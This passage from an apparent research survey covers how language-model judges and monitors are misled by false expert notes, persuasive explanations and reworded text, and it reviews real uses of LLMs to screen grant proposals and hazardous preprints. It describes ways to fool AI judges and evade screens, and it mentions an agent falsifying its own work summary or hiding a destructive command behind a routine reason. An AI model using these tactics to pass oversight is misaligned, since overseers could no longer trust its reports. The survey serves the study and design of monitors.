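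A model judge may mention a label in its reasons, but that doesn't prove the label affected its verdict. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. To find out whether a label influences a judge, a developer has to change the label and compare the verdicts.

### Claims about an agent's work

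A judge that cannot look up the facts has some justification for relying on an expert label, because real experts tend to give better answers. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) removed this justification in *Grounded but Not Immune* by giving judges the tools to check. Their judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as reorganising files or fixing a software bug, and could open the files, query databases and run code. Automated checks supplied the correct verdicts.

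The November 2026 study tested four models as judges on about 980 tasks. Each judge first assessed every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows each judge's accuracy without the note, and what it would be if the note appeared only on tasks where the judge had been right.

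| Judge | Accuracy without the note | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% |

This is the worst case, because it assumes that someone knows which verdicts to contradict. When the note contradicted every verdict, the models also corrected some of their mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 was then about as accurate as before, at 75.1 percent, but Opus 4.7's accuracy still fell to 62.3 percent.

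In one task, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the database evidence strongly indicated success, but it still marked the task as failed, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified the errors that the notes caused. The panel found that in 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude judges' errors, the judge found the right answer but gave the expert's answer instead. In other cases, the judge invented a requirement that the task had never included, or stopped looking too early.

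Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording, using only Sonnet 4.6. The judge had a list of seven or nine possible errors and had to mark the ones an agent had made. The researchers measured how many of the errors it had left unmarked it now marked because of the note. A plain assertion that the work contained the errors led it to mark 65 percent of them. When the note said that an expert had flagged the errors but asked the judge to verify them, the figure was only 22 to 24 percent. (There was no answer key for this part, and all the agents had failed their tasks, so some of the added errors may have been real.)

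The effect also depended on the source of the claim. The judge marked 80 percent of the remaining errors when the note attributed the claim to a domain expert, 69 percent for a reviewer, 62 percent when the note named nobody, 54 percent for an automated checker and 38 percent for an earlier model judge. Naming an expert therefore added about 18 points compared with naming nobody, but most of the effect occurred without it. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

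A false note could cause a false alarm, by persuading the judge to fail good work, or a false approval, by persuading it to pass bad work. Averaged over the four judges, false alarms were easier to induce on four of the five sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Correct passes changed to fails | Correct fails changed to passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
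| Command-line work | 28% | 5% |
| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

The researchers suspect that the software tasks differ because the judge can see passing tests, which make it harder to condemn good work, or because the models have seen these well-known tasks in training. An agent seeking approval would have to turn a refusal into an approval, which is usually harder than the reverse, but it could still succeed fairly often. Even on the command-line tasks, a false note reversed one in twenty correct refusals.

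Warnings help judges avoid some errors but make others more likely. Telling Sonnet 4.6 in one sentence that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18 to 5 percent, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30 to 12 percent. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026) found a similar trade-off when judges used a record with gaps in it to check whether documents were up to date. A warning about the record helped GPT-5.5, a Gemini model and a Claude model catch most or all of the faults they had missed because of the gaps, but their false alarms rose to about the level seen with no record. The experiment used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed small effects.

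### Plausible explanations

In these experiments someone other than the author vouched for the work, but authors can also argue for their own work, as applicants do in every proposal. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding an explanation to an answer in October 2026, using 14 models that can read images. Each model judged a proposed answer to a question about a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan. The researchers used 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, and presented them with or without an explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini.

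Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers and 23.3 percent of the correct ones on average. Adding an ordinary explanation lowered those rates to 29.7 and 12.6 percent. The judges became more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers, but not clearly better or worse at telling them apart.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates these two changes. Let $R_w$ and $R_c$ be the shares of wrong and correct answers that a judge rejects, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Then

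$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right].$$

A higher $d'$ means that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, $c$ falls from about −0.46 to −0.84, while $d'$ rises only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. The explanations had the same effect as lowering the standard for approval in a licensing office. In principle, a developer could compensate by making the judge stricter, but the size of the shift varied a lot between models. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones.

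The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they were given an explanation. On a separate set of pictures, however, explanations made Luna more accepting.

Overt persuasion worked no better than plain explanation. The 41 rhetorical techniques tested lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for an ordinary justification. Knowing the subject only partly protected the judges. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93 percent of the time, persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 percent.

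### Arguments in hard legal cases

A good argument ought to change some verdicts, so being open to influence isn't always a fault in a judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) looked for a way to tell when a judge is too easily persuaded. They took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, so neither side was obviously right. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Then 20 judges, counting several models more than once at different reasoning settings, each decided cases after reading one argument from each side. The first results appeared in April 2026.

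Every advocate argued both sides equally often, so each would win half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. The more persuasive advocate in a pair won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest and weakest advocates met, the stronger one won from 63 percent to more than 90 percent of the time.

A judge can score well on this test by deciding at random. GPT-5 nano, set to minimal reasoning, seemed the hardest to persuade. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its decision in 58 percent of cases, so it was probably deciding more or less at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11 percent of cases with the same reversal.

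The judges behaved differently when they were given only one side's argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, reversed its original decision in 11 percent of cases when it was shown an argument for the other party, but in 55 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to that decision. The four set-ups of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed theirs in at most 11 percent of cases after such a reply. These reversals matter for any screening system that lets applicants respond to a refusal, as BIS does before it denies a licence.

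It is less clear whether the judges were responding to legal substance or to style. Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. These advocates beat otherwise identical ones in all eight comparisons, which suggests that substance mattered, but the advantage was usually small. Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments. The model judges had rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest and GPT-4o's lowest. Both graduates also rated GPT-5.1's highest, but neither rated GPT-4o's lowest. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments could not provide a firm standard.

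### Technical wording without a label

None of the evidence so far isolates the effect of jargon, because expert labels add authority and explanations add length and content. Chen, Zeng and colleagues came closest in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, published in September 2026. They rewrote the abstracts of 300 machine-learning papers with more advanced terminology and more complicated sentences, left the rest of each paper unchanged, and gave both versions to seven automated reviewers, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-32B and several systems built for peer review. They left out authority cues and tested extra length separately.

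The technical rewriting did not help on average. Across the seven reviewers, the mean change in score ranged from a loss of 0.16 points to a gain of 0.01, and five gave lower scores. Papers that had scored below average gained, while those above average lost. This resembles Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon makes only poor explanations more satisfying to people, but it could have a simpler cause. If a paper scored badly partly because of a quirk in how the model responded to its wording, almost any rewording would tend to raise its score. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with all their other kinds of edit, including padding and emotional appeals. Testing neutral rewrites of the same abstracts would show whether technical vocabulary has any additional effect.

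The edits also changed vocabulary and sentence structure together, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of jargon. In one of Cai's control conditions, the judges saw an explanation written for a different question in the same field, which had suitable vocabulary but was irrelevant to the answer. All 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer. Generic filler also made them slightly stricter. Technical-sounding text apparently has to support the answer before it makes a model more likely to accept it. In April, *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) put patients' medical questions to models in technical and plain language. The way a question was slanted affected the consistency of the answers in both styles.

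In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) compared human and model reviews of the same papers. Zheng used 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted from 2018 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 81,850 reviews that a single family of models wrote in early 2025. The analysis separated specialist terms from long general words and controlled for abstract length.

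In 2018, human reviewers scored an abstract 0.14 standard deviations higher if it had one standard deviation more of the long general words. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared. The model reviewers gave such papers an advantage of about 0.08 in both years. Human reviewers probably changed less than these two years suggest, since the advantage fell by only about 0.05 on average between the earlier and later years. Still, they seem to have discounted elaborate prose once anyone could produce it with a language model, which is sensible if fluent writing has become a weaker sign of competence. A model judge will not make this adjustment unless someone updates it.

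Zheng did not alter any papers, so the model reviewers may have been responding to something else that the papers with more complex words had in common. This could explain why complex words seemed to raise scores in Zheng's study but lowered them for most of the reviewers in Chen's experiment.

### Comparison with human readers

Accompanying text can lead both people and models to give bad work a higher mark, but the kind of text that does so may differ between them. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers were more satisfied with circular explanations when they contained scrambled, meaningless terms. The image judges did not give higher marks for filler or irrelevant technical text. These tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but it would be easy to test a model on the landfill explanations, with and without "dryholysis".

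Human reviewers also defer to earlier decisions, as Coast IRB and four German committees did, but this evidence comes from observing a few boards. In Brown's experiment, the same judge assessed the same work with and without a false claim, so the experiment could measure how often the claim changed the verdict. A committee can't repeat a review in this way because its members would remember their first discussion of the protocol.

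Only the experiments on models provide evidence that judges fail to mention what influenced them. In the 2015 neuroscience experiment, some students gave the brain references as a reason for their choice, but the researchers did not measure how often people left them out. The effect of reversing the order of two legal arguments also has no counterpart in the human experiments on jargon.

Models resist some cues better than professionals do. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, American federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case, and a sympathetic defendant influenced them more than precedent did. Law students paid more attention to precedent. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated the experiment with language models, beginning with GPT-4o, and found that they decided more like the students. A sad story might therefore sway a model less than a claim that an expert has already checked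 the facts.

All these comparisons are limited because none included the strongest models available by late 2026. The "expert" label result comes from GPT-4o, which was old by then. Newer judges may ignore labels that swayed GPT-4o, but more capable models have not reliably been more resistant. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of Brown's four judges without the false notes and the least accurate with them. Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, though it had an advantage on two of the five task sets, where it judged work by another copy of itself.

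## Language models screening real proposals

Some funders have begun trying language models on real proposals, mainly because they receive more applications than their reviewers can handle. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* that competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, have nearly doubled since 2017. The success rate has fallen from 36 to 19 percent, and decisions on major schemes often take more than 18 months. The rules generally let applicants use AI to draft proposals but forbid reviewers from using it to assess them, which makes the backlog worse.

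Most funders that use AI in selection use it only to find suitable reviewers. A few have let it influence which proposals the reviewers see, and which mistakes are worse then depends on the purpose of the screening. When a funder screens for merit or for fit with a competition, a false refusal is usually worse than a false approval, because later reviewers can still reject a bad proposal that gets through. When it screens for hazard, a false approval is the mistake that can hurt people. Officials may also screen for projects that the government disapproves of politically, and then there may be no correct answer to check the results against.

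### Keywords and a language model compared

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of screening 959 proposals to an Indian national programme for fit. A committee had already sent 323 of them to peer review and rejected the other 636. The programme favoured research on policy over research on technology. One method looked for keywords that reflected these priorities, and the other had a language model decide whether a proposal's stated objectives matched the programme's themes.

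| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices kept | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices wrongly excluded | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejects let through | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |

Recall is the share of the cases a screener should find that it does find. Here these are the proposals the committee chose:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{committee's choices kept}}{\text{all of the committee's choices}}$$

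The keywords kept 255 of the 323 proposals the committee chose, and the model kept 148. A method that kept every proposal would have perfect recall but save no work, so the number of rejected proposals let through matters too. The keywords let through only 19 more of these than the model did while keeping 107 more of the committee's choices, so they were better at telling the two groups apart as well as more lenient.

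The model may have had an unfair handicap. The researchers do not name it, and they added a rule that automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases outside the programme's scope, so the rule could be to blame for some of the 175 wrongly excluded proposals. They also describe no separate set of proposals for developing the keyword lists. If they refined the lists on the same 959, the keywords would do worse on new ones. (The paper calls the keyword method TF–IDF, after a formula that gives more weight to words that are common in one document and rare in the others. But according to its methods section, keyword matches alone decided the result.)

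Regardless of these figures, keywords have the advantage that an official can point to the missing words if a rejected applicant asks why.

In a hazard screen, a recall of 46 percent would mean that more than half of the dangerous proposals got through.

### Planted flaws

Measuring recall requires knowing the right answers, and a committee's decisions are only a rough guide to them. Thorne and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately damaging proposals. They took six computer-science applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation, and prepared 42 kinds of damage, such as inflating budgets, removing key staff, compressing timetables and deleting the explanations of acronyms.

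The reviewer was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that could run offline to keep the proposals confidential. It reviewed proposals in three ways. In the simplest, it read the whole proposal at once. In another, it reviewed four groups of sections separately. The most elaborate was a "council" in which the model played five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who ranked each other's reviews before a chair combined them. The table gives the percentage of reviews that clearly identified the damage, calculated from the published counts.

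| Type of damage | Whole proposal | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funder's call | 35 | 53 | 32 |
| Budget | 26 | 36 | 25 |
| Timetable | 21 | 27 | 14 |
| Impact | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| Team's competence | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Clarity | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 15 | 28 | 14 |

Section-by-section review scored an average of 0.29, and each of the other methods averaged 0.17, with half credit for partial identification. The overall detection rate was 21.2 percent. The council used far more computing than a single reading but did no better, perhaps because all five characters were the same model reading the same long document.

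Reviewing by section also made the scores more consistent. About half of their variation reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14 percent for a single reading and 11 percent for the council. But reviewing by section was harsher, by about 1.2 points on a six-point scale, which may explain part of its higher detection rate.

The results were best on fit with the funder's call, but they may slightly overstate the model's ability. For this test, the researchers altered the call instead of the proposal, and they suspect that the model noticed the changes because it had seen many similar calls in training.

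The model never flagged acronyms whose explanations had been removed, or random abbreviations. By contrast, when four experienced members of the council's review college read sections of the original proposals before the experiment, several of their comments concerned unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think the model infers a plausible meaning from the context. If so, it fills gaps much as Cruz and Lombrozo's readers did. A model may well interpret "washout" correctly, which would make it more useful than a lay reader, but it would be less useful when a term is meaningless or only the applicant knows what it stands for.

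Six proposals from one university and one small model are limited evidence, and a stronger model might catch considerably more flaws. None of the planted flaws endangered anyone, so the experiment tested only screening for merit.

### Two human checks

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used language models to help screen proposals in a real funding competition. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, by Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, describes the system. The team includes Foundation staff and contractors, but it is fairly open about the system's failures.

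The Foundation's health programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in twenty. Its three models are small language models pretrained on biomedical text and used only to classify proposals. The developers trained them on the full text of earlier proposals and the scores reviewers gave them. A proposal is a candidate for removal only if all three models independently place it in the lowest of three classes. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to peer review as usual.

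In 2022 the Foundation ran the system in parallel with its normal process, without letting it affect any decisions. The models unanimously flagged 116 of 546 proposals. The human reviewers restored 30 and agreed with removing the other 86. One of those 86 won funding in the normal process. If about 5 percent of applicants won, removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about four winners, so the system probably did better than chance, but the numbers are small.

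The reviewers also saw 13 proposals that no model had flagged. They recommended discarding one of these, and it too won funding. Both winners they had recommended discarding were unlike the projects that usually succeed in the competition.

The system went into use in 2023, when the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Reviewers rescued 35 of them and confirmed the removal of the other 63. Over the two years, reviewers rescued 65 proposals, none of which won funding, and failed to rescue the one flagged proposal known to have deserved rescue. The human check may still have been worth having, since a rescued proposal could have won. Nobody can tell whether the system wrongly discarded any good proposals in 2023, because the 63 never reached peer review. The developers plan to treat discarded proposals as examples of poor ones when they retrain the models, so a wrongly discarded proposal could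 teach the system to discard similar ones.

At a workshop after the trial, the reviewers worried that the models would learn the prejudices of the few people who had scored earlier proposals, and would penalise unusual ideas. They also thought that knowing an algorithm had rejected a proposal might influence them, much as a note claiming that an expert had disagreed influenced the model judges in Brown's experiment. The Foundation replied that hiding the algorithm's decision would force them to do a full review, which would defeat the purpose of the screening. It reminded them that sending a poor proposal to peer review does much less harm than discarding a good one.

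Many reviewers questioned whether the savings justified the effort, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The Foundation rejected a lottery for now because about 30 percent of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that applicants cannot appeal.

### A one-line question about grants

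In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to screen grants on political grounds. The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which refers to efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature, rated existing grants' connection to DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new White House body for cutting spending, then took over the review.

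According to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York on May 7, 2026, neither of the two employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had any experience administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox began with a keyword list that included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT on the grants staff had marked as not applicable.

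For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted not knowing how ChatGPT understood it. Neither employee read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a museum of fine metalwork and for a whaling museum, citing the latter's plan for an "inclusive" exhibit. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, saying it would contribute to understanding Roman history. Another project would use multispectral imaging to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. Its description was mostly technical, but ChatGPT picked out a phrase about Jewish thought.

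McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible but untested, and the wording of the question could explain much of the result. Almost any project about people relates to diversity or inclusion in some way, so the words "at all" set the cutoff about as low as possible. Running the same descriptions again with a definition added to the question would take little effort and might separate the two explanations.

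The court did not calculate the share of grants that ChatGPT flagged. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, lists a court exhibit in which Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions (ACLS, 2026). McMahon writes that DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI and cancelled them on that basis alone. If all of these were among the 1,162, the share was 91 percent. But DOGE's final lists also included grants that the NEH's staff had rated, and according to ACLS, Fox marked as involving DEI every grant that the staff had considered at risk. The court's total may therefore include grants that ChatGPT never flagged.

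Fox and Cavanaugh later added hundreds of grants that they considered either related to DEI or "wasteful", TribLive reports. The cancellation lists eventually included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the previous administration were kept. Most of the cancellation notices went out between April 1 and 3, 2025.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, was supposed to have the final say. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons in the spreadsheet. He noticed that some of the reasons showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to spare those grants, but added in the same email that it was DOGE's decision. Fox and Cavanaugh refused his request. The "la Caixa" reviewers, by contrast, knew they were checking an algorithm and could overrule it.

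In court, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The discrimination would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* reports that the court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them.

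### Preprints with possible hazards

Screening for hazard is closer to what an automated monitor does, but there is less evidence on it. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for dual-use research on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They describe screening about 52,000 preprints, but a language model read only a small fraction of them.

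The researchers searched 52,713 titles and abstracts from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous microbes and toxins, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361. GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could help a pathogen infect new hosts. The researchers flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

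A flag did not mean that the research was improper. In a separate check, the method flagged a study of how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, though the researchers describe the study's goal as legitimate public health work. No expert panel checked a large sample of the results, so it is unknown how many of the 232 deserved a flag or how many dangerous papers the model missed.

As a control, the researchers scored 500 preprints that the keyword search had excluded. These averaged only 0.02, which suggests the search did not discard large numbers of worrying papers. However, dangerous preprints are rare, and 500 is a small sample for finding them. Even if none of the 500 had been dangerous, as many as 300 of the 50,352 excluded preprints could have been.

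The result also depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the preprints that passed the keyword search an average score of 1.16, while GPT-OSS-120B gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1 was also not very consistent with itself. The researchers measured its agreement across the three runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, their standard for firm conclusions. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, on whether an abstract revealed how to make or obtain something dangerous, one of the most important judgments in a hazard screen.

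The model also received only titles and abstracts, but the dangerous details of an experiment are more likely to be in its methods. The Indian model received only the objectives, and ChatGPT received a short description of each NEH grant. These short texts take less work to screen, but authors write them to make a good impression.

### Rewording to get past a list

A keyword screen gives applicants a reason to change their words. The whaling museum could have deleted "inclusive" from its description and built the same whale skeleton exhibit. A scholar of Native American history would have found it harder to avoid "tribal" and "indigenous", and might have had to choose a different topic. In general, people can evade a political word list most easily when their projects have least to do with what it targets.

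Many of the words on Fox's list had previously helped applicants. The law that created the NEH directs it to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of tribal communities. The grantees had written for reviewers who followed that law, and could not have known that someone would later search the same sentences for reasons to cancel their grants.

In a merit screen, rewording a proposal does limited damage. An applicant to the Indian programme who learned the keywords could add some policy terms to a technology project, but experts would still read the proposal afterwards. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues likewise say that someone might be able to write a nonsensical proposal that gets past their models, but it would fail at peer review and waste only the reviewers' time.

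A hazard screen may have no such second stage. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword search misses relevant work described in other words, so that work never reaches the language model. Godbold and colleagues found the same weakness in searching for "gain of function". An author who wanted to avoid attention could use a less familiar name for a microbe, and a language model could suggest one in seconds.

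Replacing the word list with a language model would make simple substitutions less effective, because a model can recognise many synonyms. It would not help if the applicant left the hazard out of the abstract. None of these researchers measured how applicants changed their wording after learning how a screen worked, so it is unknown how quickly a screen that works on old proposals would stop working on new ones.

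## Which screening practices would carry over to automated monitors

Review bodies have adopted practices such as asking for animal data and searching public registers, often after an embarrassing failure. An automated monitor could copy many of these practices. Some depend on things that software lacks, such as a reputation to lose, but others should work better for software than for people.

The table rates eight practices. "Tested" means researchers have tried the practice on language models and it improved the models' judgments under at least some conditions. "Plausible" means evidence from humans gives a reason to expect the practice to work, but direct tests on models are missing. "Doubtful" means tests on models suggest little benefit.

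| Practice | Rating | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the request plainly | Tested | Training on accurate restatements |
| Judging outcomes instead of labels | Plausible | A way to predict or observe the outcome |
| Demanding underlying evidence | Plausible | Evidence that the requester did not write |
| Checking outside records | Tested, when someone supplies the record | Access to complete and accurate records |
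| Fixed questions, answered part by part | Tested | Questions that people have tried out on harmless requests |
| Separate readers with different roles | Doubtful for copies of one model | Readers who make different mistakes |
| Vetting and signed attestations | Plausible | A link between the vetted person and each request |
| Audits, planted cases and later checks | Tested for planted cases, plausible for the rest | Varied test cases and people who can recognise a hazard |

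### False alarms when hazards are rare

A monitor usually sees far more requests than a committee does, and hardly any of them are hazardous. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 requests, 10 of them hazardous, and that it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 9 hazardous requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 57 is correct.

If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, finding those nine requests takes about 85 hours. A reviewer would be tempted to dismiss flags unread. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 harmless requests.

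A practice that helps a monitor catch more hazards may still not be worth adopting if it also raises the false alarm rate by a percentage point or two. False alarms are a much smaller problem for an ethics committee that considers six studies in an afternoon.

### Restating the request plainly

When people had to explain a text in their own words, jargon lost about half its advantage, probably because they noticed steps the text left out. A monitor could likewise write down what a request is meant to achieve before deciding whether to allow it.

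*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) had human annotators read 1,275 difficult requests, most of them worded to disguise their purpose, and write a sentence about what each user was really trying to do. It then used these sentences to train small models that state the user's goal before classifying the request as safe or harmful.

The models' F1 scores combine the share of harmful requests a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Across five public tests, a small Llama model averaged 0.749 before training. A version that wrote down the goal but earned rewards only for correct classifications averaged 0.818, and a version that also earned rewards for stating the goal accurately averaged 0.836. GPT-5.4, a much larger model without this training, averaged 0.815.

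Just asking a model to restate a request is less reliable. The untrained Llama model's statements of the goal matched the annotators' statements less closely than those statements matched each other. Even after some training, a model's statement often followed the request's cover story, which made it no better than a critique that repeats the applicant's jargon. On two of the three sets of requests examined, about two-thirds of this model's errors were harmful requests it had labelled safe.

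About 30 percent of these errors remained under all three improved training methods, and many of those involved dual-use requests. This is discouraging, because review bodies find proposals with both good and bad uses the hardest. Some of the errors may be debatable, though, since the annotators agreed only moderately about which requests were harmful.

A monitor that checks an AI agent's actions could avoid adopting the agent's framing by having one model describe what a command does without seeing the agent's reason for it. The monitor would then compare the description with the reason. If the reason is "routine log rotation" and the description is "deletes the only record of this morning's work", something is wrong. This arrangement is only a suggestion. Ferrao and colleagues tested requests from users, not commands, and they had models state goals, which is a different task from translating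 technical terms.

Giving every proposal the same layout would also help. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five model judges strongly preferred text formatted with markdown, the simple code for headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Ordinary software can strip out the formatting, because doing so doesn't require understanding the proposal.

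### Judging outcomes instead of labels

The label "gain of function" is a poor guide to which experiments are dangerous, and applicants choose what to call their work. The 2026 US policy instead goes by what the research could produce, which doesn't depend on what the applicant calls it.

OpenAI applies a similar idea in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes training that focuses on the model's answer instead of only on whether the request looks bad. The graders classify the user's intent as benign, malicious or unclear. The unclear category covers dual-use requests, such as a request for code that would get the user back into their own account but could also get into someone else's. The graders also rate how helpful an answer is and how severe the harm from it would be. On their four-point helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1 and a partial answer or useful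 alternative scores 3. The model therefore has options between full compliance and refusal, just as an ethics committee can ask for changes to a proposal.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton argue in *Know Your Scientist* (2026) that keyword filters and output screening suit biology badly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, reports that a bill in the US Senate would require these companies to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. Some analysts think that comparing sequences may not be enough and want screening based on function, but this would require the predictions that Feldman and colleagues say nobody can yet make reliably.

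The outcome of a software agent's command is often easier to check. A developer can run the command on a copy of the system and list the files that change, much as an official could count an installed lathe's axes. The test works only if the copy behaves like the original, and it won't reveal effects that appear weeks later or on someone else's computer. Outcome-based screening is therefore plausible for monitors, and more so for an agent's commands than for a biologist's questions.

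### Demanding underlying evidence

Two ethics boards stopped GAO's fictitious surgical gel by asking for documents that a real company would already have but an impostor would need to fabricate.

An automated monitor can request the same basic explanation 10,000 times, without the embarrassment that can stop lay members of ethics boards from asking. But the model that reviewed British grant proposals never flagged the unexplained acronyms, apparently because it inferred what they meant. A developer would have to instruct the monitor to request an explanation whenever a step or definition is missing.

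A monitor must also give the evidence more weight than other people's opinions of it. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, model judges opened the files, found the right answer and then deferred to a note from a supposed expert. Showing a monitor such notes only after it has recorded its own verdict might help, although nobody has tested this.

With an AI agent, the best evidence is something the agent can't edit, such as a log kept by separate software. The agent's own summary of its work is weaker evidence because the agent could falsify it, as GAO's investigators did when they forged a CV. None of these studies compared a monitor that could request documents with one that could not, so letting monitors request them is a plausible but untested practice.

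### Asking authors to explain their work

Reviewers can also demand evidence that authors understand their own work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a computer science conference, now requires authors to send a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. The organisers write in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for authors to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. They worry that these authors could not answer basic questions about their own results.

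STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human must give the talk, which should show the authors' own understanding. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

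This demands a lot of authors but fairly little of reviewers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 committee members split the videos so that one person watched each, they would spend about seven hours apiece.

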